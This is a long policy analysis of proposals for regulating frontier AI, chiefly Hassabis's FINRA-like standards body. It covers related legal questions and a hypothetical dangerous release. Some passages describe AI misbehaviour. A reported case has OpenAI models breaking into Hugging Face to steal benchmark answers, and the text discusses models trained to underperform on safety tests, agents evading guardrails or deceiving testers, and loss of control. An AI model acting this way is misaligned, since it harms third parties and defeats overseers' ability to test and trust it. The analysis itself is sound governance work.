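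They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build expertise and let them share information about risks. It would not license every model. Countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could begin without waiting for the United States and China, which should not be able to hold up the work.

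This agency's functions are surprisingly similar to those of Altman's forum. Both would set standards and analyse risks, both could begin with a coalition of willing countries, and neither proposal includes inspectors. They differ on who leads. Chesterman and Hall have the better case on legitimacy, since the people affected by AI live everywhere, but their agency would have less to bargain with. If the two countries with about 90% of the largest machines' computing power stayed out, the agency could publish good standards, but it couldn't test most frontier models before release or offer anyone access to them.

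The meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July showed both the appeal and the limits of the UN. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, academics and civil society. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report. But the panel deliberately makes no policy recommendations, and the United States sent a working-level official. According to Tanner and colleagues, who cover more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, governments' first priority was help building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

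China is building a third option, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it by the end of a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China presents it as a way for countries to develop their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and saw it as more show than commitment. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

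Those open models are the more serious problem for Altman's plan, because a government that dislikes the forum's audits, or fears another American shutdown, can use them without joining a Chinese organisation. Some companies were already turning to Chinese models, or combining them with American ones, where the American ones were too expensive or hard to get.

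## 14 July: Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body

Hassabis also worries about powerful models that anyone can download. On 14 July, the day he published his plan, he told Axios that within 18 months such models could have today's dangerous cyber abilities and much graver biological and nuclear ones, and be beyond any government's control. He wants the United States to set up a new standards body within months. AI companies would pay for most of it, and the government would supervise it. Submitting models would be voluntary at first, but later a frontier model would have to pass the body's tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis therefore asks for considerably more than Altman does, because OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release a model regardless of what CAISI finds.

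He describes the body in about 600 words, roughly half of his essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Most of the rest explains the urgency. He thinks artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away, and that it could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He also says companies and countries are racing towards it faster than anyone is learning to understand it. In June, Google had published a longer corporate version of the plan, the white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls the body a "frontier AI regulatory organization". The white paper fills some gaps in the essay, though in places it proposes less.

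### From a benchmark score to a condition of sale

The body would start by choosing benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and setting thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". In Frazier and Walker's *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (2026), Google's president of global affairs also prefers a capability threshold to a compute threshold. Hassabis doesn't say who would run the benchmarks to determine which developers the rules cover. Google's white paper offers a practical solution, which is to start with the familiar compute threshold of 10^26 operations as a placeholder and promptly replace it with a capability standard.

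A Frontier Lab would then share its new models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". That makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that shared its model the night before launch would still comply. *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn's (2026) assessment for Fortune, describes the period as at least 30 days, which is stricter than Hassabis's wording. The body would also encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, protect their computer systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. If someone found a critical vulnerability after release, the developer would work with the body to fix it.

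Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", formalisation "could quickly follow", and products would then have to pass them to enter the US market. Hassabis sets no date for this and does not say who would judge whether the tests were ready. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, understands the practical case for starting voluntarily but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Hassabis's sequence is reasonable, since nobody should ban products based on an unproven test, but he could have named a date by which someone had to decide. The deadline he gave Axios, "before year-end", was only for getting the body running. In mid-September OpenAI was still working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

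The essay also does not define "pass". A high score on a hacking test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, but the developer might still release it safely with strong safeguards, or to a few vetted partners. Hassabis does not say whether the body would judge the model's raw abilities, its safeguards or the risk that remains when both are taken into account. This is the essay's most important gap, because the power to block a release could be severe or trivial depending on the pass mark.

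Hassabis wants the body to update its thresholds "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", and he would exempt all models below the frontier. If the body raised the thresholds whenever the frontier moved, the downloadable models he fears could become exempt while keeping dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Fixed thresholds for each danger would avoid this, but the number of models to test would then grow every year.

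### What the body would test for

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and "other high-risk domains". On national security matters, the body would work with federal agencies and the Energy Department's National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. The laboratories' scientists can use information that no private tester could hold to judge whether an answer about a weapon is dangerous. Google expects the body's staff to get security clearances where needed, and Walker says the body's work would complement classified government testing, not replace it.

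Testing AI models, unlike examining stockbrokers, could produce findings that are themselves national security secrets, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A standards body with early access to every leading company's models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend deciding in advance what the body publishes, what it tells only the developer and what it classifies. Otherwise, they expect officials to keep widening the classified category. Hassabis does not discuss publishing results.

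He also wants tests of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Testers would look for attempts to get around safety guardrails and for signs of deception. They would also check that a model's written reasoning stays readable to people, because reading it is one way developers can notice deception. The list also includes digital watermarks on AI-generated images. Watermarks are useful against fakery, but they seem out of place on a list with biological weapons, and Google has a commercial interest in them. Its white paper asks Congress to require watermarks "like SynthID", which is Google's own.

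All these tests take place shortly before release, which is too late to catch dangers that arise earlier inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported later in July that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own internal testing. Hassabis says keeping control of self-improving systems will require robust safeguards, but he gives the body no explicit role in checking models that a company uses only internally.

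### Secret tests and how to game them

A public benchmark becomes less useful once it is saturated, meaning that models have improved until they all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Developers can also overfit a model by tuning it to the test questions until its score overstates what it can do elsewhere. This can happen by accident when the questions and answers end up in the training data.

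To address the first problem, Hassabis would have the body review its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace the saturated ones. To address the second, he proposes held-out tests, which the developer never sees. The body would at first write tests in consultation with the developers, because they have most of the expertise, and would later develop the skill to write its own. It would also encourage independent auditors to help with assessments and new benchmarks.

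Held-out tests work only if they stay secret. If the body ran its questions through a developer's ordinary online service, the developer could record them, so the body would need its own copy of the model or a secure way to run the tests on the developer's computers. This is one reason it would need the "necessary compute resources" in Hassabis's budget. The body would also have to retire questions as they leaked, which makes secret tests expensive to maintain.

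Keeping the tests secret helps less against a developer that wants a low score. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but here a high score on hacking or biology would bring more scrutiny and perhaps a ban. A developer could submit an early version of its model, or train the model to underperform on topics likely to be tested. Hassabis's reply is that companies will want to be labelled Frontier Labs. He writes that the label would carry "significant prestige", and he told Axios it would be a nice asset to have. That may persuade a new company eager for recognition, but the label would matter much less to Google or OpenAI, whose customers already know they are at the frontier. It would be an even weaker incentive once failing a test could prevent a company from launching its model.

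Nguyen and colleagues object more fundamentally that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Testers often do not report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate describes a model as it was on one day, although its developer keeps changing it. They would rather certify a company's testing process and monitor its models continuously, and they want the body to state plainly that its early findings are provisional. Quarterly updates deal with saturation but not with uncertainty. The voluntary stage is perhaps Hassabis's best answer, because the body could make its early mistakes before anyone's product depended on the result.

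### What the voluntary stage adds to the June order

The first stage closely resembles the framework Trump had already ordered. Section 3 of that order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days. Axios' *DeepMind's AI watchdog plan* (2026) concluded that Hassabis was effectively endorsing what the administration had begun, while asking for clear standards to keep it from becoming ad hoc.

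The order's classified threshold, however, covers only cyber abilities, and Hassabis would add biology and deception. He would also let a body with outside scientists on its board choose the tests. His plan leads to mandatory requirements, which the order disclaims.

The government's 30-day period ends at the first limited release to partners, while Hassabis's ends at "release", which he does not define. Google wants the standards body to exist alongside the government's early access, so a developer might go through two reviews. Running them together would save a month, but the government would need to share some of what it found, and much of that would be secret.

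The White House completed its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Hassabis's body could offer clearer standards by publishing its thresholds and keeping only the test questions secret, though he does not promise this.

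### Foreign models and models anyone can download

Hassabis writes that the rules could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". In the voluntary stage, a Chinese developer would have little reason to give an unreleased model to an American organisation that works with American security agencies. It would have more reason once it had to pass to sell in the US. Kahn thinks the body could set standards for the world, much as many countries rely on the US drug regulator's decisions about medicines. A foreign government could still escape the rules by building a dangerous model for its armed forces and never offering it to American customers.

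Enforcement inside the United States would be incomplete too. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) details a body like the one he had proposed in April, three months before Hassabis's essay. He would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model unless the body had certified it. This rule would reach most businesses, but a determined individual could get around it.

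Open-weight models are harder to regulate, because a developer abroad can post the weights and have no further involvement. Thomas would therefore put the duty on whoever runs the model for users in the United States. The supervising agency would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those it had cleared. A company that used one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous. Hassabis's promise that developers will fix vulnerabilities after release also means little for these models, because nobody can make every user replace an old copy.

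Under Thomas's version, foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not help write them. Foreign nationals could not get clearance for the most sensitive tests, and he thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American safety rules. Hassabis says only that the Frontier Lab label would be open to any organisation that met the benchmarks. How to treat foreign companies was already a practical question a week after his essay, when Kahn reported that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

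### How FINRA regulates brokers

Hassabis cites the precedent of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

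FINRA receives no tax money. Brokerages pay it annual fees that depend largely on their income and staff, and charges for trades and for registering employees. They cannot avoid these fees by leaving, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. Expulsion therefore effectively shuts a firm out of the US securities markets, as Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) explains.

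To adopt a new rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC normally has 45 days but can extend this to 240. Some routine changes, including many fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

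In 1934, Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the industry's rules and punishments. Cato concludes that an AI body would probably follow the same path and become a slow federal agency in all but name.

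If each new benchmark counted as a rule and went through a process like the SEC's, the agency could take up to eight months to approve a test that the body planned to replace after three. Congress could avoid this delay by letting the body change individual tests freely within broad rules the agency had approved, but would then have to decide whether lowering a pass mark was a technical update or a new rule.

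### Where the comparison with FINRA breaks down

The main job Hassabis has in mind for the new body, a compulsory test of AI models before release, is more like the FAA's approval of an aircraft than FINRA's work. FINRA's examiners check how a brokerage treats customers and keeps its books, but they do not certify that a company's shares are safe to buy. "FINRA for AI" describes who would run and pay for the new body much better than what it would do.

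The AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA. No single brokerage matters much to FINRA's budget, but a handful of frontier developers would supply most of the AI body's money. In the voluntary stage, one of them could threaten to leave and take much of the budget with it. Thomas thinks rivalry would help, since each company wants the body to look closely at its competitors. That seems plausible for a rule that hurts one company more than the others, but all of them would gain from a low pass mark.

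Electricity offers a better precedent for the move from voluntary to compulsory rules. Google's white paper cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes standards for the power grid. The industry founded it as a voluntary council in 1968, after a large blackout. Congress did not provide for mandatory standards until 2005, two years after another blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Hassabis wants AI rules to become compulsory "quickly", but does not explain what would make Congress act faster this time.

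### Industry money, industry staff and the board

Kahn's main criticism is that FINRA has a poor record with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large firms found an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but in the first year it labelled none. A consulting firm, SLCG, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. (SLCG advises law firms in disputes over securities, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers.)

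Hassabis's reply is mostly practical. He says the body needs substantial funding to hire world-class researchers and pay for large-scale computing, and industry has the money. Thomas says a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress pays civil servants. This is a strong argument for charging the companies, but they could be charged without controlling the budget. Thomas would charge the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate, so no developer could cut off the body's funding by withholding its share.

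Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hassabis, because those companies could switch agencies and a developer would have only one standards body. Nguyen and colleagues still propose a sensible remedy. They would use only money from outside the industry to pay for defining "safe", and let the companies fund shared testing equipment. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access to models, including internal ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or its models.

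Staffing could be a more lasting weakness than funding. Most people who can test a frontier model already work for a frontier developer or could soon do so. A tester who expects to apply for a job at Google next year has a reason to judge Gemini leniently. Hassabis hopes good pay will attract talent, but good pay would not remove this incentive. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to make testing a profession in its own right.

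His other protection is the board, which in the essay "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He went further with Axios, proposing that a majority of members be independent and that these include winners of the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. According to Thomas, FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, so an independent majority alone would not distinguish the AI body from FINRA, which Warren criticises.

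Thomas also doubts that the board needs Turing winners. Technical staff would design the tests, and the board would mostly approve rules and settle disputes, so he would look for people with political judgement and experience of challenging companies. Scientific eminence doesn't guarantee independence either. Turing winner Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and another winner, John Hennessy, has chaired Google's parent company. Hassabis does not say who would appoint the members. Thomas would require independent candidates to have the support of both the industry members and the existing independent members, and would let the supervising agency veto the choice.

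Kahn concludes that FINRA may not be the best model for AI but may be the closest thing to regulation that the Trump administration will accept. That is a reasonable judgement about the politics of July 2026, when several technology executives quickly praised the plan, but it makes FINRA's weaknesses no less likely to reappear in an AI standards body.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA's opponents are also arguing in court that it is unconstitutional. In March 2022 FINRA fined the brokerage Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered it expelled for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. Alpine argued that FINRA exercises government power without the limits the Constitution places on government.

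Two of the constitutional arguments would matter for an AI body. The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving a private organisation coercive power unless a government agency keeps the final say. The Appointments Clause requires people who exercise significant federal authority to be appointed in the ways the Constitution sets out, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate, and FINRA's executives are not appointed in any of these ways.

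In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The majority did not decide the Appointments Clause question, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). FINRA changed its rules to allow for the review, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, as AltsWire recounts. The Trump administration had urged the Court to refuse, but it argued only that the case had come too early and did not defend FINRA's structure, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

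The case returned to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She held that FINRA is a private organisation, so its staff are not officers of the United States, and stressed that the SEC can review nearly everything FINRA does. Alpine would have to take its claim that it has a right to a jury trial directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). One of Alpine's lawyers said Alpine would appeal to the D.C. Circuit, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. In July another case raising the same kind of objection, Washington Legal Foundation's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026), was before that court.

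The foundation filed a brief against FINRA in that case. One of its lawyers argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that a FINRA for AI would be unlawful for the same reason as FINRA itself: "The presidency can't be privatized" (Morgan, 2026). Howell ruled the other way, and Congress has used similar bodies for decades. But a design that depends on winning this argument would start with years of litigation.

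The 2024 decision is more useful as a guide to drafting. If FINRA cannot put a firm out of business until a government agency has reviewed the case, a court might well apply the same rule to a private body that keeps a model off the market. A brokerage can keep trading during the review, but an AI developer whose model had failed could not sell it, so the agency would need a short deadline and enough expertise to question the body's findings. Cato would leave testing to private bodies and have federal agencies make or promptly review any decision to block a model.

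A stronger agency would bring back the political control that a private body is supposed to reduce. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas relies on the private board for independence, but if the agency can overturn the board's decisions, a president who disliked one developer could still put pressure on the agency.

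### What only Congress could do

Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president organise private industry for national defence, to begin the voluntary stage. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust claims while they wrote testing guidelines. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy models that did not meet the guidelines.

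| Part of the plan | Possible under existing law | What a new law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers can volunteer | A duty to take part |
| Funding | Companies can contribute | Compulsory fees |
| Passing the tests | Agencies can make it a condition of their purchases | A condition of the whole US market |
| Government supervision | CAISI can review the guidelines | An agency that approves binding rules and hears appeals |
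| Slowing development together | Legally risky | An antitrust exemption or a direct duty to stop |

FINRA depends on most of what is in the last column. Without a law, the body would be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but would have no compulsory membership and no power to enforce its rules. Hassabis does not mention Congress in the essay, and his phrase "formalisation could quickly follow" makes the hardest political step sound administrative.

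Congress would also have to choose the supervisor. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a body under the SEC. The SEC oversees self-regulatory organisations for stockbrokers, and Congress has given energy regulators a similar role for the power grid and the Federal Trade Commission one for horse racing. Kahn therefore overstates the SEC's position when he describes it as the only agency with explicit authority to oversee such organisations. The SEC would also need a new law to extend its authority to AI models. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department as supervisor. Thomas would build on CAISI, which has the most relevant expertise, but its director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

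### Slowing down together

Near the end of his description, Hassabis writes that the system could become stricter if the situation required it, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". This is the most ambitious idea in the essay, but he mentions it in only one clause. Labs would need to coordinate because of a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies increasingly see a need to slow down, according to the article, but can't risk doing so alone because a rival would take the lead.

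Hassabis does not say whether the board, the government agency above it, or the companies themselves would decide that a slowdown was necessary. Anthropic had recently said it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Hassabis's clause specifies none of these. His plan also gives the body no obvious way to enforce a slowdown. The body could keep a finished model off the American market, but a company could continue to train a better one in private, and a Chinese company with few American customers could ignore the arrangement.

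Antitrust law may forbid such an agreement anyway. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that a coordinated pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

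Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who were not their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who could sue even if the federal government approved.

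The legal risk depends on how the pauses are arranged. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the companies have little reason to trust one another. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Hassabis's standards body comes closest to this option, which Felstead considers more defensible but not safe, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

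Two securities cases suggest, by analogy, that a slowdown would be safer under antitrust law if a government agency with authority from Congress ordered or approved it than if it rested on a vote by a board that included the companies' own representatives. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates the exchange had fixed for its members, because Congress had given the SEC authority over those rates and the SEC had actively used it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court refused to exempt the exchange from antitrust law after it told its members to cut off a rival dealer without a hearing, a decision the SEC had no power to review.

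The government could reduce the uncertainty before Congress acts. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for views on a replacement, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). In new guidance, the agencies could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal. The guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

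Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. The standards body could supply the threshold and run the test. Congress would then have decided who could order a slowdown, and the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

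## 16 July: where the three plans agree and where they differ

On 16 July, two days after Hassabis published his plan, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared it with Amodei's and Altman's. The column listed five points of agreement: independent testing, one governing system, American leadership, concern about cyber and biological threats, and rules that cover only the few most powerful models. It listed one disagreement, over whether the government should be "the sole final referee". It called Amodei's plan an FAA for AI, Hassabis's a FINRA and Altman's an IAEA. A day later, The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* repeated the comparison and described the disagreement as being about how much power Washington should hold.

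The Axios column is fairly accurate about what the three men were saying in public, but less so about what they would put into law. It leaves out OpenAI's blueprint, which contains nearly everything the company had proposed for the United States. As a result, it compares Amodei's and Hassabis's plans for regulating companies at home with Altman's plan for cooperation between countries.

### Checking the points of agreement

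Axios was right that all three men worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that none of them wants to regulate ordinary AI products. Anthropic's plan would exempt companies below its financial thresholds, Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and OpenAI wants its compulsory test "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems".

The column doesn't mention self-improving AI, which all three plans address. This issue concerns what happens inside the companies as well as what their customers do. OpenAI's blueprint says it could be "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade". Anthropic lists automated research as one of its four risks, and Hassabis expects self-improving systems to need robust safeguards.

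Axios reported that all three wanted outside scrutiny before a model reached the public. That is true of OpenAI's blueprint and Hassabis's plan, which would both eventually require an outside test before release, although a model could go on sale untested in their early stages or if CAISI ran late. Amodei's essay also seems to require outside scrutiny before release, but Anthropic's framework never requires a test at that point. It requires only that an evaluator review the developer's work regularly.

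The claim about one governing system is wrong in an important respect. Axios described bodies that can limit access to models they consider too dangerous, but OpenAI writes that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". Altman's forum could deny models to countries and companies that break its rules, but that is different from keeping a dangerous model away from everyone. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared five companies' positions in November. Working from OpenAI's public policy agenda and an essay on state laws, they found that it had not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. In its June blueprint, OpenAI says CAISI should not have that power.

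All three men want the United States to lead. Only OpenAI clearly wants this instead of a "fragmented patchwork of states", though Axios attributed that view to all three. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published the day before the column, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked states to pass laws that mirror one another until Congress acts, and warned them against adding much to the shared provisions. Anthropic wants states to keep "full authority to legislate" unless Congress passes a strong law. Hassabis does not mention state laws, and Pielemeier and colleagues found no explicit position on preemption in Google's white paper.

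Axios also overstated the disagreement by writing that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release "immediately, from Day 1". In Amodei's essay, the government would act in light of a third party's assessment, and the framework gives developers six months to start working with an evaluator. Congress could also begin with a milder version. The government would not be the only judge of the risk, because the framework offers courts as a check on the agency and would let Congress forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk.

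### The plans side by side

The table's entries for Altman on American law come from OpenAI's blueprint, which the company published under its own name. The entry on other countries comes from his *Financial Times* article, as SiliconANGLE quotes it. "Not addressed" means the plan's main texts contain no answer.

| Question | Amodei and Anthropic | Altman and OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
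| Which models are covered? | Those of developers that train with more than 10^25 operations and meet a revenue or spending test | The "most capable" models; threshold left open | Models above benchmark thresholds that the standards body sets |
| Who tests? | The developer, then an independent evaluator, private or governmental | CAISI, with periodic checks by certified private assessors | The standards body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories |
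| Which risks? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; self-improvement | Cyberattacks, biological threats, "other high-risk domains", deception by AI agents |
| Does outside testing come before release? | Apparently yes in the essay; not required in the framework | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Voluntary at first, compulsory later |
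| Who decides on release? | The developer, unless an agency or court intervenes | The developer | The developer at first; later the model must pass the test |
| What follows a failed test? | Possible fines, a ban on further models, or limits on models in use | CAISI recommends changes; the developer publishes the findings and its response | Not addressed for the voluntary stage; later, no release in the US market |
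| What follows a missed deadline? | An overdue evaluation counts as a violation by the developer | If CAISI is late, the developer may release without penalty | Not addressed |
| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law replaces them on frontier safety | Not addressed |
| Open-weight models? | Not addressed separately | Not addressed separately | Covered at the frontier, exempt below it |
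| Other countries? | A coalition of democracies that denies chips to adversaries | An American-led forum that offers access to those who follow its rules | An American body first, then an international consensus |
| Who pays? | Left open; government money or a common industry fund are options | Congress for CAISI; not addressed for the forum | Mostly industry |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans treat delay in opposite ways. If CAISI ran out of time under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could go ahead. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer whose evaluation was overdue could be banned from releasing further models, even if the evaluator caused the delay. Anthropic's rule gives a developer a strong reason to hire an evaluator early and answer questions quickly, while OpenAI's gives it little reason to help a struggling agency finish. But Anthropic's rule would be harsh on a company that could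 not find a qualified evaluator, and there may be very few in the first years.

Hassabis's plan deals directly with open-weight models, but Amodei's and Altman's do not. This is a serious omission, because developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### One dangerous model under three plans

Suppose a large American developer has finished a new model. On a Monday, testers report that the model gives serious help to people attacking power grids, even with its safeguards on. The testers think an attack could do more than $1 billion of damage, which would count as catastrophic under the state laws. The developer thinks they have exaggerated and plans to release the model on its own servers the following Monday.

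None of the plans would reliably stop it in the first year. Hassabis's would still be voluntary, so the developer could ignore the standards body's advice. The developer would also keep its "Frontier Lab" label, because Hassabis awards that for high benchmark scores, which might include scores for skills such as attacking power grids, and not for safe releases.

OpenAI wants the compulsory test to begin only when CAISI has enough skill and staff. In the first year the agency would probably still be hiring, and the developer would have submitted its model voluntarily. The duty to publish CAISI's findings is part of the compulsory process, so it might not apply yet. The developer would have to publish a transparency report, but that report would give the developer's own account of the risks.

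The result under Anthropic's framework would depend on when the warning came and what powers Congress had given the agency. During the first six months, the developer might have no independent evaluator. If the warning had come from voluntary government testing, the agency might be unable to use it, because the framework ties a violation to the developer's own risk assessment or to the required independent evaluation. From the seventh month, the agency could use an evaluator's warning if Congress had given it the power to act on one. If Congress had chosen the milder start, the agency might only be able to impose fines for missing paperwork.

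The developer might give way without any legal order. OpenAI had held GPT-5.6 back from the public for 13 days because officials asked it to. In September, when Axios asked Altman about the government's voluntary review of a later model, Astra, he replied, "But we of course did it." But a developer can more easily agree to a test than accept a bad result. If persuasion failed, the fastest way to stop the release would be an export-control letter from the Commerce Department, like the one that led Anthropic to switch off its models in June. It would take effect at once. This power is outside all three plans, but none of them would remove it or settle the dispute over its legal basis.

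Once the plans had matured, the results would be very different. Hassabis's plan would be the most certain to stop the release, because the model would have failed a test it needed to pass. No official would have to act before Monday. The developer could fix the model or ask for another test, and perhaps appeal, though Hassabis does not describe an appeal. But the model would need to pass only to enter the American market. The developer could still release it in Europe or Asia, where someone could use it to attack an American power grid.

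Under a mature version of Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to step in. In the strongest version, it could impose a ban itself, perhaps on the day it read the evaluator's report. In the weakest, it would have to sue and ask for a fast-tracked hearing or a temporary order, and Anthropic does not say how quickly a court would have to respond. A judge who read "as deployed" literally might make the agency wait until after Monday's release, which could expose the public for a few days.

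OpenAI's blueprint gives nobody the power to block the release. CAISI would recommend changes, the developer would reject them, and the model would go on sale on Monday. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own reply. Publication might help grid operators fix some weaknesses in time, but it would also show attackers which model to use, so CAISI would need to keep some details secret.

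Even the government could keep buying the model after it did badly in a safety evaluation, because OpenAI would bar federal agencies only from using frontier models that "have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation". Congress could close this gap by requiring agencies to consider the result. Altman's forum would add little pressure, because it could only cut the developer off from other companies' models. Altman does not propose that the forum also control access to markets, although Axios counted that among its means of pressure.

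In this example, Hassabis's plan, which Axios compared to FINRA, works more like the FAA than Anthropic's framework does. That depends on the compulsory stage arriving, for which Hassabis gives no date, and on Congress following his essay rather than his company's white paper. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, the white paper would have a developer certify its own model to the new body before releasing anything "significantly more capable". A developer that sincerely believed the testers were wrong could presumably still certify its model.

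### Veto, supervision or publicity

The three plans disagree about what the federal government should do when a tester and a developer reach different conclusions. Amodei would let the government overrule the developer, although his company's framework does not commit to a way of doing so. Hassabis would have the government supervise a separate body whose test the developer must pass. OpenAI would have a government agency run the test and make the developer publish the result.

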